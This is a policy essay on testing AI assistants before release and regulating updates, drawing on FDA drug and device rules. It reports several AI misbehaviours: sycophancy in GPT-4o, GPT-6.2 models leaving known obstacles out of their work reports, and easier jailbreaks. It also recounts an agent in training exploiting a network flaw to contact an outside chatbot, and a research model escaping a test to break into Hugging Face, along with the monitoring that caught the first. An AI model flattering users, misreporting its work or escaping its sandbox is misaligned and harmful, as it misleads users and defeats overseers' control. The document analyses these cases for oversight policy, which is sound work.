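OpenAI promised to formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only rough measurements or testers' impressions, and even if A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

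Within about three months of the post-mortem, OpenAI had both an offline test for sycophancy and a way to measure it in live conversations. It released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and reported in the system card that the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of prompts, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, where a lower score is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

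OpenAI also documented at least one update that kept the old model name. In October 2025, it published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the version launched on 3 October. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. It reported that the October version gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted.

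OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on mental health, hallucinations and several kinds of deception, but no heading in its chapters on safety, health and alignment mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may have tested for it under another name, but readers who want to compare the model's sycophancy with GPT-5's have no obvious place to look.

The release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 tested the promise more directly, because OpenAI knew the models had a problem with honesty and released them anyway. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to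 jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules), so it adjusted what they refuse.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at the launch there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback on the larger model was negative.

OpenAI promised to consider such faults as possible reasons to block a launch, and it may have kept that promise by considering these and deciding that the benefits outweighed them. But the promise sets no threshold, so almost any release is compatible with it, and outsiders wouldn't normally hear about a launch that the company had blocked. If OpenAI had said that no new version may omit known obstacles more often than the last one, anyone could have checked GPT-6.2 against that rule.

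### Other faults, found sooner or later

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users found the new model cold. The problem resulted from a deliberate decision, and furious users alerted the company almost immediately. According to Particle News, Altman acknowledged mistakes in the rollout, gave paying users GPT-4o back and adjusted GPT-5's tone.

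This case illustrates a problem with treating complaints as a warning sign. Users objected loudly to a model that, by OpenAI's measurements, flattered them less. Some had legitimate reasons, such as losing overnight a tool they had learnt to work with. But a regulator that counted complaints might have ordered the company to restore the more sycophantic version.

Companies can study a model's manner before users complain about it. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI, responded to the dispute with a double-blind comparison, in which neither the evaluators nor those running the test knew which model was which. The 490 paid evaluators spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, or about an hour and a half per person, so a large developer could finish such a test in a few days.

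The problems that led to the October 2025 update lasted longer. OpenAI replaced the August version of its default model after seven weeks, and until then people in distress were more likely to get poor responses. OpenAI had to consult clinicians and build new tests before it could measure the improvement. A rollback would have been quicker but may not have helped, since nothing suggests that the previous model handled such conversations well.

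Detection can be much faster when a company has already decided what to look for. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was still in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A program can recognise an attempt to reach the internet more easily than a slightly excessive compliment, which partly explains why detection took minutes in this case and days for the GPT-4o fault.

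That monitoring was new. In July 2026, a research model had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. More testing gives a capable agent more time in which it can do damage, so a rule that requires testing has to require secure conditions as well.

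### New reviews in 2026

After the breach, OpenAI tightened its process and described the new version in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A model now goes through research, then use by OpenAI's own staff, then public release. According to 日本時事新聞, each move to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI can withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

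The middle stage resembles a small clinical trial in which employees are the subjects. They use the model for real work while the company monitors it, and the company uses what it learns to decide on public release. OpenAI says it required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra. But employees are a poor sample of the public. They mostly use the model for work, so the company is unlikely to learn much about how the model responds to a teenager who talks to it every night.

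OpenAI has also simulated a release by having Astra redo more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its programming assistant. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, an earlier model. With its users' consent, a developer could use the same method on ordinary conversations to count how often a new version praises a bad idea that the old one questioned.

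OpenAI hopes to go further and write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and offers initial guidelines while the company works on a formal framework. The guidelines apply to training runs, so they aren't yet a standard for releasing an assistant.

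Outsiders have gained more access too. OpenAI arranges third-party tests of its most capable models before release, and the GPT-6 Astra card includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI invited the assessors, and the subjects it announced for them relate more to dangerous agents than to flattery.

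### How long testing lasts

These stages have no published minimum length. In April 2025, The Decoder described reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness there, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That may be true of scripted tests, but automation doesn't shorten the time a person takes to become dependent on an assistant.

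The gaps between releases give a rough idea of how long outsiders have to study a model before it is replaced. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about once every ten weeks. It published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and launched the model's successor 75 days later, on 17 November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Researchers who began a three-month study of GPT-6 Astra's users on the day the card came out would still have been collecting data when the successor launched. The gaps don't measure how long OpenAI tested each model, since it can test one while it trains the next.

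OpenAI does accept delays when it is worried enough. In August 2026 it paused about two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and according to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% extra computing power. It took both steps because of the risk of cyberattacks and escaped agents.

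## What governments require before a release, and what they are considering

OpenAI decided for itself how to test the April 2025 update and whether to release it, and the law still leaves most such decisions to developers. Three American states have passed laws on the most capable models, the European Union requires some testing, and in June 2026 the US government restricted two models without a statute written for the purpose. Nearly all of these measures address catastrophes such as large cyberattacks, and few address how an assistant treats its user.

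### Laws already on the books

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

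SB 53 does not require any particular test or waiting period. It mainly requires companies to keep their own promises, so a developer can comply by promising little and risks a fine if it promises more and falls short. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets the incentive to promise little, because anyone can compare them and embarrass the company with the weakest.

New York's legislature originally went further than California's. Its RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in December 2025 to replace the text with wording taken verbatim from SB 53. She signed the act that month after legislators agreed to amend it along Californian lines, replacing the ban with disclosure requirements. It takes effect in January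 2027.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier developers. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls it the strongest framework of its kind in the country. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a draft federal bill released in June might override all three state laws.

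The EU's AI Act requires testing for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must run evaluations, try to make the model misbehave, and reduce any "systemic" risks they find. Developers of all general-purpose models must document them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to The Framework Newsletter (2026). A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. Companies that sign it send a safety report to the EU's AI Office around the time of release, but they don't wait for a response before releasing the model.

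The code singles out the same four dangers as OpenAI's governance framework. The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, come closer to premarket review, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

California's SB 243 is the main exception to this focus on catastrophe. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That definition may well include a general-purpose assistant with memory. Operators must publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, make clear that the chatbot isn't human if someone could reasonably think otherwise, and remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. They don't have to test the chatbot before release or show that the protocol works.

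### How Washington came to restrict two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the Trump administration became more interested in testing. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) covered the government's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to reports the day before, officials were also considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which would have required the government's consent before release, as is the case for drugs.

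The idea did not last in that form. At the end of May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* mentioned reports that officials were renegotiating the planned executive order. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a social media post in which the White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models and said that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

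President Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to Ropes & Gray, another law firm, the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the design of a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

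The 30 days are therefore the maximum period of early access, and a developer can offer a week or none at all. The FDA's 30-day review before human trials, by contrast, is compulsory.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. A letter from five senators, published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), gives the rest of the chronology:

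| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables them worldwide |
| 26 June | The department lets a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration |
| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls on Anthropic's models |

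The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this had found only minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find too. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also pointed out that the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, as part of an effort that took thousands of hours.

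The government and the company had tested the model together but still disagreed about whether it was fit for release, because they had not agreed on what the model had to do to pass. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling every model that had one would halt nearly all releases. More weeks of testing would not have settled the disagreement, but a written standard might have, for example one that allowed jailbreaks that gave an attacker nothing beyond what older models already offered.

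OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The government asked it to begin with a small group of partners, and it did so without being ordered to. Sam Altman announced the change as "bad news". According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The restriction lasted about 12 days, compared with 18 for Fable 5.

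In early August, the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order required and decided not to publish it. Only the companies that might take part would know the details, according to Forlini (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting on the framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that those attending agreed to it.

The next agreement, a one-page White House accord, was public. Six companies signed it on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, each company is to have four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and a board that independently supervises safety. Trump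 called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks treated it as settling the matter of responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

In December the signatories and the administration's AI task force set deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company would not break the law by missing a deadline.

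### Voluntary cooperation or a licence in practice

WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the framework in the June order as voluntary. The framework relies on incentives to take part, gives officials no statutory power to enforce it and doesn't make release depend on approval. WilmerHale contrasts this with the regimes in the European Union and China. Ropes & Gray agrees that the framework is legally voluntary but expects wide participation to turn it into a standard that companies feel they must meet.

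The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order is voluntary "in name only" because the government decides which standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when they can be released to the public. After the Fable episode, OpenAI knew what could happen to a company that displeased the administration. The think tank doesn't deny that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and it says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it objects to the secrecy, which would let a president delay one company's model to favour a competitor's, or demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release.

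For the most capable models, the second reading is more accurate. A request is harder to refuse when the official making it has just shut down a competitor's product, and OpenAI changed its launch within two weeks. But the evidence is limited to two episodes, each of which lasted less than three weeks.

Even so, this isn't approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. The Trump administration has used something like a veto without publishing the tests a model has to pass. Companies can't prepare convincing evidence that they meet a standard they haven't seen, so the veto gives them less reason to test well and more reason to stay on good terms with officials. Some secrecy makes sense for a benchmark of hacking skills, but it would be hard to justify for a rule about flattery, because officials could publish the pass mark and keep only the test questions secret.

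The five senators, all Democrats, also objected on commercial grounds. They argued that customers who can't predict whether an American model will be available may turn to Chinese ones, and reported that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the Fable suspension. They asked the administration for its criteria, legal authority and appeals procedure, and called for a statute. Anthropic also wants a statute, and said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

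### The bills in Congress

Congress has had proposals of this kind since at least September 2025. *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (Nextgov, 2025) describes a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require developers of advanced AI to go through a federal evaluation programme before selling it across state lines or abroad. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

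By December there were three more ambitious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a programme of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | How a release can be blocked | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order (in force) | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | No power in the order itself | Classified cyber benchmark |
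| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can stop it | Set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | It can't go ahead without approval | Conditions for approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government can stop a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, since a covered model would need approval before release. The SAFE AI Act also requires models to meet a standard, but a release would go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary decided that the model seemed unacceptably dangerous and intervened. A developer that had done too little testing would have to wait under the MONITOR Act, but under the SAFE AI Act weak evidence might help it, because the Secretary would have less to object to.

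Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, and Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, hasn't formally joined the new bill. The July version put an even heavier burden on the government, which would have had to convince a judge to block a release. If a verifier judged a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill. Courts protect companies from arbitrary officials, but they are slow, and a product can reach everyone in two days.

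That version also had a disclosure rule much like California's. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), developers would have had to publish a transparency report before or when they deployed a new or substantially modified model. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The flattering GPT-4o was fully deployed for about four days. A single violation lasting that long would have led to a fine of at most about $4 million, which OpenAI could easily have afforded.

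The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally, which addresses Helen Toner's objection that a barrier to public release ignores risks from internal use. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

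Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but consider its timing the biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If OpenAI kept replacing its flagship models every 75 days, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, it would release about seven more before the main duties applied. Some delay is unavoidable because the regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards first. A law about models' everyday behaviour could start sooner by requiring developers to publish the results of tests they already run.

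In June 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework that includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition tied to government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these requirements rely on methods that don't yet exist. It argues that the blueprint's duties are steps in a sequence, and that policymakers would have to complete the early ones before the later ones could work.

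### Who should run the tests

In medicine, the company runs the trials and the regulator checks them. Two of the three bills would instead have private verifiers examine the models. The SAFE AI Act would send in government staff, so it resembles bank supervision more than drug approval.

Developers know their models best and can test them fastest, but they also choose which results to take seriously. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers relied on good quantitative results and released a model update despite testers' unease. A rule that relied on in-house tests would at least need outside checks.

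Government testers don't depend on the developer for their income, and they can see classified information about threats. Money is the immediate obstacle. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls too small to assess models systematically. If the six companies that signed the accord each made five major updates a year, about as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, CAISI's whole budget would provide $500,000 for each of the 30 releases and leave nothing for research. Developer fees could pay for more testing, as industry fees do at the FDA, but they would raise the same worry about industry influence.

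Private verifiers could expand faster and pay salaries closer to the industry's. Another reason to license them, according to the Washington Examiner piece, is that nobody yet knows when a powerful model has had enough testing, and competing organisations might work out the science sooner than a single agency. Third Way would accept either CAISI or private verifiers, as long as vetting is mandatory and CAISI is properly funded.

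The main danger is that developers will shop for a lenient verifier. Europe has had this problem with medical devices, whose makers choose and pay a private "notified body" to certify them. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV said PIP had deceived it, which may be true, but an inspector whose client can take its business elsewhere has a weak incentive to be suspicious. Legislators could reduce the danger by having the regulator assign verifiers to companies and retest a sample of their work. A binding standard would also help. The revised FRONTIER Act lacks one, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

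### Everyday behaviour

Most of these measures would have done nothing about the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The June order deals with hacking. The state frontier laws and the EU's code were written to address disasters, and it is doubtful that an update like that one counts as a substantial modification. Third Way compares AI vetting with the vetting of cars and medicines, but it wants to prevent cyberattacks and other catastrophes. The Washington Examiner piece proposes making verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and leaving everyday chatbot harms to voluntary state schemes.

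As written, the White House accord covers more than hacking. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. OpenAI didn't intend GPT-4o to praise bad ideas, so an auditor who applied that standard literally could have reported the fault. The same auditor would have to pass a companion chatbot whose designers wanted users to find it hard to leave. But the accord was a response to agents that hacked other companies, so the first auditors will probably spend most of their time on hacking.

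Governments have good reasons to test for catastrophic risks first, since a pandemic can't be reversed and a model that can help start one is dangerous even if few people use it. But the institutions built for that purpose are poorly suited to testing for sycophancy. An NSA benchmark requires classified information and specialists in cyberwarfare, while testing whether an assistant endorses users' mistakes takes a few thousand conversations that the developer hasn't seen and some people to judge the answers. Surge AI's blind comparison after the launch of GPT-5 took 750 hours of evaluators' time, which would cost $75,000 at $100 an hour. A state consumer agency could afford that, even for dozens of releases a year.

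It might also be safer to keep the government out of the judging. An official who decides whether an assistant agrees too readily with its users will eventually have to decide whether it does so about politics, and the Center for American Progress fears that kind of power. A licensed private tester could apply published criteria to questions about medicine, money and personal decisions, and leave politics out. The regulator would check the tester's methods and wouldn't need to grade individual answers.

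## Deciding which changes must be tested

A testing rule has to specify which changes require a test. A developer may edit its assistant's system prompt several times a month and retrain the model every few weeks. If every edit requires a full test, the developer will spend much of its time testing trivial changes, such as corrected typos. If the rule covers only models released under a new name, it will miss updates like the one in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users. Drug and device regulators have faced this choice for decades, because manufacturers keep changing products after approval.

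### Changes to an approved drug

US rules divide changes to an approved drug into three groups, according to their potential to harm its identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. The regulation, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, published in the eCFR, sets these duties (an NDA is a new drug application):

| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
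| Substantial | Get the FDA's approval before selling the changed drug | A new formula, even for inactive ingredients; a new synthesis that may alter impurities |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before selling it | Some new containers that don't affect the drug's quality |
| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | A code stamped on a tablet; less of an ingredient that only adds colour |

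During the 30 days, the FDA can reply that the change needs approval or that the file is incomplete, and the company must then hold the drug back. If the agency later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug. The company must assess the effects of every manufacturing change before it sells the drug made with that change, even if it only has to report the change in its annual report.

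The rules are more lenient for changes that make the label more cautious. A company that learns of a new side effect can usually add a warning as soon as the FDA receives the notice, but it needs approval to weaken one. A rule for assistants could include a similar exception, since a developer that finds its product giving dangerous advice shouldn't have to wait a month to stop it.

Drug companies can also agree with the FDA in advance on the tests and pass marks for a particular type of manufacturing change. Once the FDA has approved such a protocol, it may let the company report those changes under a less demanding category.

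### Changes to a device, and plans agreed in advance

The maker of a device cleared through 510(k) needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets either condition, and if it decides not to make a new submission, it documents the change in its own records. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires an application, with some exceptions.

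These rules are awkward for makers of AI devices, who improve them by retraining on new data and might need a new submission each time. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for three documents. A description of modifications lists each planned change and the expected performance. A modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it against pass marks set in advance, and deliver the update to users. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

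The FDA says a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes, which must keep the device within its intended use. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, so the agency can seek to have it seized. The maker usually needs a new authorisation to change the plan.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The maker also had to confirm that the new version did no worse than the previous one in subgroups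 of patients.

Few makers of AI devices use predetermined change control plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers concluded that there must be unidentified barriers. Use may be growing in radiology, where *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The public summaries of these plans gave no thresholds for when worsening performance would lead to retraining.

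An assistant's developer would find it hard to write such a plan. Fibresolve has one intended use, and two numbers capture most of its performance. An assistant has no single intended use to stay within, and a change like "make the assistant warmer" isn't specific enough to verify. A plan for an assistant would have to limit the results of changes instead. For example, it could allow any edit to the system prompt that kept the assistant's scores on a list of harms within agreed bounds.

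### How small differences add up

Each device in a chain of 510(k) clearances can differ only slightly from its predicate, the older device its maker compared it with, while the last device differs greatly from the first. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL artificial hip, which its maker, DePuy, had recalled in 2010, back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

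Some predicates have proved dangerous, and a comparison with a faulty product is poor evidence of safety. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) whose makers issued a class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a class I recall of its own. Recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely to have such a predicate as matched devices without a class I recall. This doesn't prove that the newer devices inherited their predicates' faults, because some types of device are riskier than others, and a maker may have fixed the predicate's fault before anyone copied it.

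Congress partly dealt with this problem when it authorised change control plans. If a predicate has changed under a plan, the maker of a new device must compare the new device with the version of the predicate that existed before those changes. However, the modified version can become a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later submission, so the version used for comparison can still change over time.

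An AI assistant goes through such a chain much faster than a hip implant does. Suppose a developer updates its assistant every month, and the law allows each version to endorse users' mistakes up to one percentage point more often than the last. If the assistant starts by endorsing 8% of mistakes and every update uses the full allowance, it will endorse 20% after a year, even though all 12 updates passed.

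If each update instead moved the rate up or down by one point at random, most of the movement would cancel out, leaving a typical drift of about 3.5 points (the square root of 12). Updates to an assistant probably aren't random. A developer that keeps the versions users rate highly will tend to push the rate upward, because people like to hear that they are right.

### Possible triggers for testing an assistant

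A legislature could tie the duty to test to how the developer changed the assistant or to how the assistant's behaviour changed. Each trigger has its own gaps:

| Trigger | Example of a threshold | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations in total | Prompt and memory changes, and most retraining if only new operations count | Every tweak to a large model, if earlier operations count |
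| New model name | The developer changes the public name | Any update under the old name | A rebranding |
| Change to weights | Any number in the model differs | Changes to prompts, memory and filters | Slight rounding of the weights to save money |
| Change to the prompt or memory | Any wording, or the memory software, differs | Retraining | A corrected typo |
| Measured shift in behaviour | A harm score rises by 2 percentage points | Harms nobody measures, and effects that take weeks | A rise that does users no harm |

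A compute threshold makes sense for identifying models that might help cause a catastrophe, but it is of little use for identifying changes in how a model talks to people. A rough formula for the number of operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, also called weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Retraining a model of 200 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of friendlier conversation takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, which is about a millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Reinforcement learning takes more computation, because the model has to write answers as it trains, but even a thousand times as many operations would be about 0.1% of the threshold.

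A rule that requires testing whenever a model's weights or prompt change is easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare the old and new files. But a prompt that includes today's date changes every day, and a store of memories changes whenever someone talks to the assistant. The rule would have to exempt these routine updates but still cover changes to the prompt's instructions and the memory software.

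A tester can measure a shift in behaviour by giving the same conversations to the new version and a reference version, then subtracting the reference version's rate of that behaviour from the new version's. Suppose the rule requires a full test when the rate of endorsing mistakes rises by at least two percentage points. With 5,000 conversations per version and a rate near 8%, chance alone typically produces a difference of about half a point. An unchanged assistant would therefore trigger a full test less than once in 5,000 comparisons. If the true rate had risen by three points, the comparison would trigger a full test about 96% of the time.

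Measurement can also detect changes that the company selling the assistant didn't make. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that device makers must re-verify a product when they change its design, but a generative AI device may drift without a design change. The supplier of an underlying model may also update it without warning. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics recalls suggesting in 2024 that device makers rerun a test every night to catch this.

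The tester has to measure the product people use. Researchers usually access a model through an API, an interface for programmers, but Stanford HAI (2025) warns that this model differs from the one in the chatbot. The chatbot's model is updated frequently and comes with personas, memory and instructions that users can edit. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA also favours testing the final product as deployed. The paper mentions changes to prompts, retrieval (how the software looks up information) and guardrails as well as to the model. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering options for such changes that range from a note in the maker's own records to authorisation in advance.

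None of these triggers is good enough alone. A sensible rule would combine them, requiring a full test for the few kinds of change that are likely to matter and a quick measurement for most of the rest.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Legislators have mostly avoided such detail by using the phrase "substantial modification" or something close to it:

| Law or bill | Which changes count | Who decides |
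|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Substantially modified" versions, which the law doesn't define | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | A significant change in how a model is deployed that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk | The developer, under criteria from the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of intended purpose | The provider at first |
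| FDA rules for 510(k) devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | The maker at first |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives three examples of changes: letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. Retraining a model to be friendlier resembles none of them, and flattery isn't a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write more detailed criteria, but they would have had to stay within that definition of catastrophic risk.

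The EU's rule exempts changes that the provider defined in advance, much as an American change control plan does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* objects that the law doesn't specify how much detail the provider has to give. A developer could try to exempt almost any change by writing that it planned to "improve conversational quality".

The FDA's wording is the closest fit for assistants because it is based on how a change could affect people. Developers would still judge their own updates, though. OpenAI expected users to find the GPT-4o update subtle, so it might have decided in good faith that the change was insignificant. A statute could reduce this discretion by listing changes that always require testing and setting a measurable threshold for the rest.

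### Sorting six changes

Suppose a law provides for four levels of duty. A full test means all the evidence that the law demands of a new assistant, including any trials with people. A short test means 5,000 scripted conversations, with a full test to follow if a harm score has risen by two points or more. Notice means telling the regulator and the public about the change no later than its release. At the lowest level, the developer only keeps a record. Six common changes might then fall out like this:

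| Change | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Full test | Any behaviour may have changed |
| Personality retraining | Full test | The developer is deliberately changing how the assistant treats people |
| New memory feature | Full test | The effects may appear only after weeks of use |
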